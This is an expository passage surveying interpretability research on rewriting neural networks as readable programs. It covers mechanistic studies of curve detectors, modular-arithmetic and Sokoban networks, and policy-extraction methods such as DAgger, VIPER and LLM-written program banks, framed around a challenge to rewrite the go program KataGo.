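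Blier and Ollivier describe a method that chooses a few random combinations of changes to all the weights and trains only the size of each combination, instead of adjusting every weight separately. A random seed is enough to reproduce the combinations. One network reached 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with about 9,280 bits of trained numbers (290 numbers at 32 bits each). But each number affects weights throughout the network in an arbitrary way, so none is likely to correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a loop or a straight line.

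A readable program can also be longer than an unreadable one, as Shapiro found with his chess trees. Clear names, separate steps and explanations take up space, and how much of them a reader needs depends on what the reader already knows. Information theorists write *K(x|y)* for the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. Nisan's hoped-for course for professional go players would use their existing knowledge as *y*. A teacher can tell a professional that a group escapes "if the ladder fails" without first explaining, as a beginner would need, that a ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board.

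This would make the description of KataGo's play much shorter wherever the play fits existing go concepts. A new concept that explained thousands of coefficients would also help, because the course could teach it once and use it repeatedly. But if no concept explained some of the coefficients, a professional would have to learn those one by one, just as a beginner would.

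## Which networks have been rewritten from a study of their internals?

In a few small networks, researchers have found a single idea that explains thousands of weights, and they have used such ideas to write replacements. They have done this for part of an image classifier and for networks that do arithmetic or process short lists. The closest case to a go program is a network that solves puzzles, which researchers have only partly explained. They have also recovered some of what strong chess networks compute, but not a program that could choose moves in their place.

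### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Ten of its neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the earlier layers produce these neurons' responses and then built their own version.

The first layer detects edges in tiny patches of the picture. Later layers combine edges into short lines, short lines into longer lines and slight bends, and those into curves. At each stage, a detector gives positive weight to smaller pieces that lie along the shape it detects. An arch detector, for example, adds up lines that rise on the left, run level at the top and fall on the right. The detector for a tilted arch uses the same arrangement, rotated to match.

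Chris Olah, one of the researchers, wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights from these rules without consulting the originals. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he called it a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The reimplemented network has about 50,000 weights, but the same patterns recur at many angles, so a reader has only about a fiftieth as much to understand. Nearly every constant also has a reason, since the position and angle of each piece follow from geometry.

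The researchers compared the two sets of detectors on computer-drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. The responses were similar but not identical. According to *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article from the same project, the original neurons respond to curves largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. The rebuilt ones were less robust to colour and texture, which a test on plain drawn curves would not show.

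The researchers had also started from an incomplete list of curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into more features than the layer has neurons, and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. Nobody could have found these by examining neurons one at a time.

In 2020, Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He suggested that somebody should try to understand one network completely, even if it took immense effort, and named InceptionV1 as the obvious choice. Filan proposed his go challenge the following year.

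### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained the whole of a small network with a simple task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. After about 10,000 passes through those pairs, the network also got nearly all the others right.

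The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as the hour hand of a clock gets from 10 to 1 in three hours. The method is easier to follow with seven numbers. To add 5 and 4, it would work as follows:

1. Each number becomes an angle, at one seventh of a turn per unit. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
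2. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22, and a similar sum gives a sine of 0.97. These belong to an angle of two sevenths of a turn.
3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the combined one. The answer 2 has no difference and scores 1.

The network repeats this on several circles. On some of them, consecutive numbers are *k* steps apart instead of one. Its score for an answer *c* is approximately

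$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

where α_k is the weight given to each circle. The next table shows why a second circle helps in the example with seven numbers, using equal weights.

| Answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

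Adding the second circle raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because answers that are close together on one circle are farther apart on the other. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested the formula by replacing the network's scores with the formula's. With five fitted constants, it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores. It also did the task better than the network, with a loss on new pairs about one fifth as large. When the researchers removed the five circles from the network, its answers were no better than chance. When they removed everything else instead, its answers improved slightly.

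The missing 5 per cent therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants correct sums, but it would still have to be explained by someone who wanted the network's exact probabilities.

This success is partly due to the task. A simple program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder would match nearly all the network's answers. The researchers knew what the network did before they studied its internals and only had to find out how. A person rewriting KataGo has no short description of its moves to start from.

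### Similar networks with different methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Only one could vary its attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so they looked alike at first. The network with variable attention added angles, a method the researchers call the Clock. The other used a method they call the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions and works out the answer from that point's direction.

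On the circle of seven numbers, the point halfway between 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 4.5. Doubling that gives 9, which is 2 after a full turn. The method works less well when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides. For 5 and 1, the halfway point is close to the centre of the circle, so its direction is harder to tell. For a circle with angle *w* between consecutive numbers, the Pizza score is

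$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\left(w(a+b-c)\right)$$

The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the second is the Clock score. The distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1. Using several circles makes up for small distances, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. When the researchers left the Pizza network only one of its circles, it was right 33 per cent of the time. With three circles, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the Clock network.

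They also checked both formulas against the Pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have concluded from the 75 per cent that the Clock explanation was mostly right and the rest was noise.

The difference between the two methods depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives the conditions under which the remainders from several divisions are enough to identify a number.

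Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed at first to have no readable method, because researchers who looked for circles in them found every possible circle in use at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the way the researchers had ordered the numbers.

Every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 3⁴ leaves 4 and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, one can add the exponents to get 9, subtract 6 because the remainders repeat every six powers, and get 3³, which leaves 6. Dividing 20 by 7 also leaves 6. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few circles matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

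A network that looks unreadable may therefore only need a better choice of coordinates. In this case, mathematicians already knew the right coordinates. A go network might need coordinates that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers had the same difficulty finding the right attributes for chess endgames.

### Automatic translation into Python

Skilled researchers did all this work by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate it with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that they update after each item. MIPS has four steps:

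1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights with changes that leave the outputs the same, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects the hidden states that occur and checks whether they form clusters. If they do, it labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. It looks for the simplest formulas that turn one labelled state into the next and produce the output, and puts them into a Python loop.

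The third step matters most because it replaces continuous numbers with discrete values that can be named in a program. For instance, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer, and the other was the carry. In plain words, the program that MIPS produced is:

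```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits x and y, starting from the right:
    digit = 1 if an odd number of x, y and carry are 1, otherwise 0
    carry = 1 if at least two of x, y and carry are 1, otherwise 0
    write digit to the left of the digits so far
```

The program adds the way people do on paper. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), it writes 0 and carries 1 in both columns, then writes the last carried 1 to get 100 (4). The researchers also used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

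Another network learned to sum the last five numbers in a list. Without the second step, MIPS turned it into a program with constants such as 198 and 483 and five variables that all affect one another. With that step, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. The two programs are about the same length, but only the second is easy to read.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of the inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Many of the tasks MIPS failed look easy for a human programmer. It could extract a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, or for tracking the largest or smallest number so far.

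Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the hidden states are slightly irregular, so a few of them get the wrong label and no simple formula fits. Other networks store information in continuous values that don't form clusters, as happened in tasks where the network had to identify which number had occurred most often.

A program counted as a success if it solved the task with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers had kept only tasks that their networks could do perfectly, so a successful program also agreed with its network on the tests. This standard would not work for KataGo, which makes mistakes that a faithful rewrite has to keep. MIPS also trains its own networks and makes them as small as it can, while a rewrite of KataGo has to start from the existing network.

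*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network literally, then simplifies the resulting program while trying to preserve its behaviour. The simplification makes the program readable, since a literal translation still contains the weights.

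The translation assumes that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a transformer, acts as a fixed linear operation. This tends to be true of networks that still work on inputs longer than any they were trained on. Earlier theory suggests that those networks should have short RASP programs, but there is no such theory for go networks.

### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error. It had no built-in search program, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

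The network has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the puzzle. The researchers examined all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the network's plan. For example, a high number on one square of a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. Earlier researchers had used statistical tools to find the plan, but a person can read it directly from these grids.

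The network builds its plan from both ends. It first marks squares next to the boxes and targets, and its filters extend these marks one square at a time until the paths meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. In one puzzle, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, but the filters slightly favoured going down, and the other path soon disappeared.

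Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the channels. When they erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also tried to force particular moves by changing the numbers in a channel:

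| Channels changed | Attempts that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Planned box movements | 86.3% |
| Planned player movements | 53.2% |

The last figure is low partly because the planned player movements matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't separate out those cases.

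The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but the researchers also used the explanation to get it to solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 grid. They reasoned that longer paths would survive if the filters that extend them were stronger, so they multiplied those filters by 1.4.

The researchers also found that the numbers in the network's plan don't measure a path's length, even though training had penalised every extra step. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this finding to make the network take the longer of two paths. This is close to what Filan wanted, because they predicted from the mechanism how the network would behave in an unusual situation.

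The researchers describe their account as partial. They couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the channels, and the 10.5 per cent drop shows that channels outside the plan matter too. Their description explains the main mechanisms but can't be run as a program in place of the network, so there is no fidelity figure to compare with other rewrites.

Plans in Sokoban are also easier to read than plans in go because there is no opponent. A plan is a single path for each box, and the network can represent it on the grid. In go, a plan has to include answers to the opponent's possible replies, which may not all fit on one picture of the board.

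### Concepts and look-ahead in chess networks

Researchers have mostly studied strong chess networks by probing them. They record a network's activations in many positions, then fit a simple formula that uses the activations to predict some fact about the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. If the formula works on new positions, the activations contain that information.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues traced how AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of the results, AlphaZero learned many human concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

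A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Earlier probes of the Sokoban network relied partly on channels that merely varied with the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the player's movements using a probe, they succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent when they used the channels they had identified directly.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's raw network in positions where it finds a single best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. They also changed the network's activations on individual squares, and the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. The network therefore uses information about later moves in those positions.

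A network can also contain concepts that people don't yet have. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. This suggests that people can learn some of what a network has learned, but a grandmaster who improves after seeing examples may not be able to state the rule.

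These findings describe some parts of a chess network. Turning them into a program would also require knowing how the network selects moves to consider and how it weighs a safe king against an extra pawn in a particular position. Interstice's coefficients would be relevant again here.

### Replacement models for language models

For language models, researchers have built substitutes that can be run and compared with the original. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a replacement for the layers that process each word separately and kept the original attention. The replacement calculates with features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, such as one for the names of capital cities.

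The best replacement model predicted the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original about half the time. The replacement is also long, with about 30 million features in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To study a single prompt, the researchers keep the attention fixed and add corrections for the difference between their model and the original. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, but only for that prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast such explanations with their own, which come from the weights and apply to every input. A go player could use the prompt-by-prompt method to examine one KataGo move, but the result would not be a policy for the next position.

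Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then isolate the parts that do a simple job, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were often small enough to follow step by step.

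The restriction makes a network of a given size less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. KataGo's main filters in 2019 had about that many weights. But a sparse go network would be a new player with its own mistakes, so it wouldn't explain KataGo. It would suit Filan's option of building a more comprehensible program if it became the best player.

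### Networks with a few hundred weights

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. *AlgZoo*, published as a challenge by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, is a collection of very small recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it.

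All 432 weights would fit on one printed page, and KataGo's main filters have more than 50,000 times as many. Yet the network that Nanda and colleagues explained has roughly 225,000 weights, and Olah's curve detectors have 50,000. In both, a strong regularity accounts for most of the weights together, circles in Nanda's network and rotation in the curve detectors. One of ARC's tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which is easy to state, but the network's weights may not have such a pattern.

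ARC also sets a higher standard than the one for the curve detectors, which only had to respond in roughly the same way as the originals. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks, Hilton (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation accounts for how well the network performs. Researchers normally estimate a network's loss by running it on random inputs and averaging the loss. Someone who understands the network should be able to estimate the loss from its weights, without running it. The explanation passes if this estimate is at least as accurate as the sampling estimate for the same amount of computation.

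The test is hard to pass because sampling a small network takes little compute. With 10,000 random inputs, the typical error in an estimated success rate is at most half a percentage point. An explanation that covers the usual cases but leaves out a few irregular ones could easily do worse. Unlike a compact proof, though, the estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

*AlgZoo* argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. It holds that they should be able to explain networks with a few hundred weights fairly easily before they can expect to explain one with billions. Filan's challenge falls between these sizes. By ARC's standard, even the 432-weight network is still unsolved.

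## Can a program be extracted from a policy's behaviour automatically?

Program extraction starts from records of a trained network's moves, which are easy to collect. An automatic search then looks for a readable program that makes the same choices. MIPS also writes programs automatically, but it derives them from a network's hidden states. Most extraction systems use only the network's choices in various positions, so they can work on networks that nobody understands, but the resulting program may reach the same choices by a different method.

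Decision trees are the most common target. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 17 papers published up to 2024 that copy a trained policy into a tree and five that copy one into a program.

### Why small errors grow

The basic method is imitation, a form of distillation in which the new model is a program. The system records the moves a trained network (the teacher) makes in many games, then fits a program (the student) to these examples.

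The trouble is that these examples come only from positions that the teacher's own play leads to. Suppose that a game lasts *T* moves, that each move can cost at most one point, and that the student departs from the teacher in a fraction ε of the positions in the teacher's games. After its first mistake, the student may face positions unlike any of its examples. In the worst case, it loses a point on every move from then on, so a first mistake on move *t* costs *T* − *t* + 1 points. Adding this up over all the moves gives

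$$\text{expected loss} \le \varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The loss can therefore be on the order of *T*²ε. With 100 moves and an error rate of 1 per cent, the student could lose 50.5 points out of 100. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would lose only about one point.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

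1. Fit a student to the teacher's games.
2. Let the student play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and fit a new student.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the best student.

The new examples come from positions the student reaches through its mistakes, so it can learn how the teacher would recover. The expected loss then grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², if the teacher could recover from any single mistake with little extra loss. This isn't always possible in Go, where one bad move can lose a large group for good.

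*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows how much the extra questions can matter. Garrido-Merchán extracted lists of rules from networks that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft and scored 221 on average. Rules fitted only to the networks' own flights scored between −467 and −240 and nearly always crashed, even though finer rules agreed with the networks on those flights more often than coarser ones did. With DAgger, the score rose from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest. On an easier task, swinging up a two-part arm, the two methods gave nearly the same results because the arm's movement tends to correct small errors.

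### Early systems

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, adds a weighting to DAgger because some choices matter much more than others and a small tree can't get them all right. Using the teacher's estimates, it weights each position by the difference between the position's value and that of its worst move. If the moves in one position are worth 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If they are worth 0.60 and 0.59, it is 0.01, so VIPER is 80 times as likely to use the first position as an example. It fits a tree to the chosen examples, repeats the process, and returns the tree that scores best.

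VIPER's best-known result was a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score of 21 in the video game Pong, using the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the picture. For a simplified Pong, it found a tree with 31 nodes, which the researchers proved never loses. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) cast some doubt on VIPER's weighting, finding that trees of a given size did about equally well in the original Pong with or without it. They suggest this may be because their trees use different tests and a different size limit.

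Neurally directed program search, also from 2018, looks for programs other than trees. Abhinav Verma and colleagues used it to extract programs for driving a simulated racing car. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill.
2. The search generates programs that differ slightly from the current one and adjusts their constants.
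3. It keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations.
4. It adds the situations that this program gets into, and repeats until the program stops improving at the task.

The programs drove more slowly than the network, but they steered more smoothly and could finish some tracks on which the network crashed. The search uses the network as a guide but scores the final program on its driving, so a program that drives differently from the network can still count as a success.

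In 2022, Leandro Medeiros, David Aleixo and Levi Lelis took this further in two games, the dice game Can't Stop and the strategy game MicroRTS. They used local search, which changes one small part of a program at a time and usually keeps the change if the program improves. The first search rewards a program for choosing the same actions as an existing player. A second search starts from the resulting program and rewards winning. Imitating even a weak player helped, because it gave the search basic information, such as that a player has to choose an action on its turn. The final programs no longer imitated the original player, but they beat the best entry from the latest MicroRTS competition.

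### Trees short enough to edit

A tree with 769 nodes is explicit, but few people could follow it. Kohler and Delfosse's system, INTERPRETER, limits its trees to between 16 and 64 nodes and converts them to Python. To make such small trees work, it also lets them test the difference between any two numbers. An ordinary tree only compares one number with a constant, such as whether the ball's height is above 50. The right move in Pong usually depends on whether the ball is above the paddle, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with many separate tests.

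The system fits ten trees, adding examples from 10,000 more moves each time, and keeps the one that scores best. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games. Trees without difference tests scored far below the networks. The method failed on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and on the Atari game Tennis. All the Atari programs read the positions of objects from the game's memory, so a program playing from the screen would also need a way to find the objects.

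Because the programs are short, a person can spot and correct odd choices. One of the six tests in a Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle where one would expect the ball's. The two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated in normal play, but the program did badly in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, and the program then played well in both versions.

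Earlier work had found that networks often make the same mistake, so the program may have copied it from the network, but the mistake may also have arisen when the tree was fitted. Even if the network used the ball's height, a tree fitted to normal games could have used the paddle's, because either would explain nearly all the examples. Only positions where the two heights differ can show which one the network used, and a search based on visited positions will rarely include them.

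Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves (end points), and remove branches afterwards. Their most successful method assumes that seldom-used branches matter least:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its score.
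4. Keep the change if the score is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

They call the fourth step a non-inferiority test. It allows a small fall in score from one step to the next but sets a limit on the total fall. If *R* is the original tree's score and *R*ᵢ₋₁ is the score before the current step, and both are positive, the new score must be at least

$$\min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \delta R,\ \phi R),\ R - \delta R\big)$$

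Suppose the original tree scores 200, with δ at 0.05 and φ at 0.8. A tree that scores 180 may fall to 170 in the next step, but one that scores 165 may fall only to 160. If pruning happens to raise the score to 230, the next tree needs to score only 190, so a lucky result doesn't block further pruning.

On a version of the spacecraft task with continuous controls, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and achieved 90 per cent of its teacher's score. A tree with 126 leaves achieved 62 per cent, and one with 32 achieved 78 per cent. Some of these differences may be noise, because the scores had standard deviations of about 90 to 160 points around averages of 140 to 240. For balancing a pole on a cart, the method cut the last eight leaves to six with no loss in performance.

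Ringer and Tokic record every accepted change, so a reader can see which branches the score depended on. But neither the test nor their results measure agreement with the teacher. A branch that the tree uses once in a thousand moves may be where an unusual habit of the teacher shows up, and this method tries to remove such branches first.

### Rules that mention objects

Garrido-Merchán's programs are in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Each program is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that applies determines the move. His system builds the list greedily. It searches for a rule that covers many of the teacher's choices and gets most of them right, adds it to the list, and continues with the positions that remain.

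In one task, DoorKey, a player on a square grid has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. The teacher is a network with 12,038 weights. One of the extracted programs has eight rules, but two of them do the same thing in overlapping situations, so seven lines are enough to state it:

```
if there is a path to the goal:  follow it
else if facing the key:          pick it up
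else if facing the door:         toggle it
else if there is a path to the key:   follow it
else if there is a path to the door:  follow it
else if the way ahead is blocked:     turn right
else:                            toggle
```

The extracted programs had a median of nine rules and matched the teacher's choice in about 91 per cent of positions on the 8 by 8 grid, where they scored 0.950 and the teacher scored 0.966. The rules don't refer to particular squares, so the programs also work on other grids. On an unseen 16 by 16 grid, they scored 0.988 and the teacher scored 0.978.

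For comparison, Garrido-Merchán fitted decision trees to the same networks. Trees that could use only row and column numbers had more than 350 leaves and scored 0.5 to 0.6 on the original grid and zero on every other size. Trees that could use directions to objects had about 15 leaves and did as well as the Prolog programs on every grid. They also agreed with the teacher more often on the original grid, in about 98.7 per cent of positions. The choice of concepts therefore mattered much more than the choice between trees and rules.

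A person supplied those concepts, and the extraction system chose which ones to use and in what order. The single step "Follow the path" calls a search routine that finds the shortest route around the walls. In a similar program for another grid, this routine and the code that describes the grid take up most of the 133 lines. Shapiro's experts likewise supplied the attributes for his chess trees.

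Garrido-Merchán also proved how large a program can become when it lacks the right concept. Suppose a policy depends on *d* continuous measurements, and a program can only compare each one with fixed thresholds that divide it into *B* parts. If the true boundary between two moves is diagonal, the error falls only in proportion to 1/*B*, while the number of cells along the boundary grows in proportion to *B*^(*d*−1). With ten parts per measurement, a single test of the right combination of measurements would replace on the order of ten cells for two measurements and ten million for eight.

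The spacecraft task has eight measurements, and the finest rule lists for it had about 300 rules but still agreed with the teacher only about 78 per cent of the time. Go positions aren't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but a go program that could test only the colours of single points would have a similar problem.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write the concepts itself. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this approach to copy networks that plan routes. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. In the vehicle routing problem, a van with limited capacity delivers to customers and returns to the depot to reload. The networks build a route one stop at a time,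 so choosing the next stop is like making a move in a game.

The copy consists of a bank of short programs and a router. Each program gives every possible next stop a probability according to one idea, such as preferring nearby cities or rescuing isolated ones that would need a long detour later. The router is a small neural network that decides how much each program counts in the current situation. If *V*ₘ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that program *m* gives to stop *a* in situation *s*, and *w*ₘ(*s*) is its weight, the copy's probability is

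$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_m w_m(s)\,V_m(a \mid s)$$

Suppose one program gives city A a probability of 0.8 and city B 0.2, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Weighting the first program 0.7 and the second 0.3 gives city A 0.59, so the route goes there. With the weights reversed, city A gets 0.31 and the route goes to city B.

Training alternates between the router and the programs. Ordinary training adjusts the router to bring the copy's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The system then selects situations where a program has a large weight but its first choice is badly wrong, and a language model reads these failures and rewrites the program. When progress stalls, the language model writes new programs for situations that every existing program gets wrong, and the system drops programs it doesn't need.

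Duan and colleagues compared the result with a decision tree and with single programs that coding agents wrote and tuned. These figures are for copies of POMO, one of their two teachers, on problems with 100 stops. "Extra length" is how much longer the copy's routes were than the teacher's when each always took its highest-rated stop.

| Copy | Salesman: agreement | Salesman: extra length | Van: agreement | Van: extra length |
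|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 84.7% | 20.1% | 69.2% | 28.6% |
| One program by a GPT-6 agent | 84.2% | 11.0% | 67.8% | 16.4% |
| Bank of programs with router | 94.1% | 3.8% | 86.5% | 3.9% |

The bank is clearly the best copy, but its 94 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Always going to the nearest unvisited city would match about 83 per cent of the choices in the good routes that Duan and colleagues analysed. If mistakes were independent, a copy with 94.1 per cent agreement would reproduce a whole 100-city route about once in 400 attempts.

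They also checked whether the programs' reasons apply to the teacher. In one test, they changed the map so that an outlying city was less remote. Both the copy's and the teacher's preference for visiting it weakened, but on average the teacher's preference, measured in log-odds, changed almost nine times as much. The programs seem to capture the direction of the teacher's preferences better than their strength.

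In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project, Tey and Jiang train the code-writing model itself. The model receives pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden function and writes a Python program. Its reward is the share of test cases on which the program's output matches the function's. On eleven hidden programs, such as one that classifies triangles, the trained model's programs matched 91 per cent of new cases on average, up from 64 per cent before training. The 91 per cent figure uses the best score reached on each task during training, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance.

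Another model had to choose its own test inputs, as someone studying an unfamiliar network would. It matched only 61 per cent of cases after training. The two experiments used different models, so the gap doesn't come entirely from the choice of inputs, but choosing informative inputs is a hard part of the problem.

Tey and Jiang also tried the method on a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they asked it whether to buy various houses, the best program matched 87 per cent of its answers by buying any house that cost less than $150,000, had more than 1,000 square feet and was more than 0.2 from a school. When they asked it to pick its favourite of two numbers, "always take the second" matched 72 per cent of its answers. Guessing would have matched half, so if the other answers follow a pattern, the program misses most of it.

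### Copying choices and copying results

All these systems use imitation at some point, but several then select or edit programs by their score.

| System and task | Program size | Fidelity | Score compared with the teacher | What the search optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues, Atari | Up to 64 nodes | Not reported | As good or better in 6 of 8 games | Fidelity, then score to choose a tree |
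| Ringer and Tokic, spacecraft | 32 leaves | Not reported | 78% | Fidelity, then score during pruning |
| Garrido-Merchán, DoorKey | About 9 rules, plus route finding | 91% | 0.950 against 0.966 | Fidelity |
| Garrido-Merchán, spacecraft | About 300 rules | 78% | 155 against 221 | Fidelity |
| Duan and colleagues, 100 cities | About 540 statements, plus a router | 94% | Routes 3.8% longer | Fidelity |
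| Tey and Jiang, house buying | One rule | 87% | No score | Fidelity |

None of these programs reproduces all of a network's choices. Kohler and colleagues achieved the only perfect match by copying a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which is simpler than a network. The published results for two of the five systems cover only how well the programs perform, so we can't tell how often those programs choose what the network would have chosen.

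The two measures can come apart in either direction. The decision tree for the salesman problem agreed with its teacher slightly more often than GPT-6's program did, but it added nearly twice as much length to the routes. Garrido-Merchán gives an exact formula that explains why. It assumes that each reward counts for γ times as much for every move one has to wait for it:

$$\text{teacher's score} - \text{student's score} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A(s)$$

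*D* is the set of positions where the teacher and student choose different moves, and *d*(*s*) is how often the teacher visits position *s*, with later visits counting for less. *A*(*s*) is how much the student would gain at *s* by making the teacher's move once and then returning to its own way of playing. A disagreement doesn't lower the student's score when the two moves are equally good, and it raises the student's score above the teacher's when the student's move is better.

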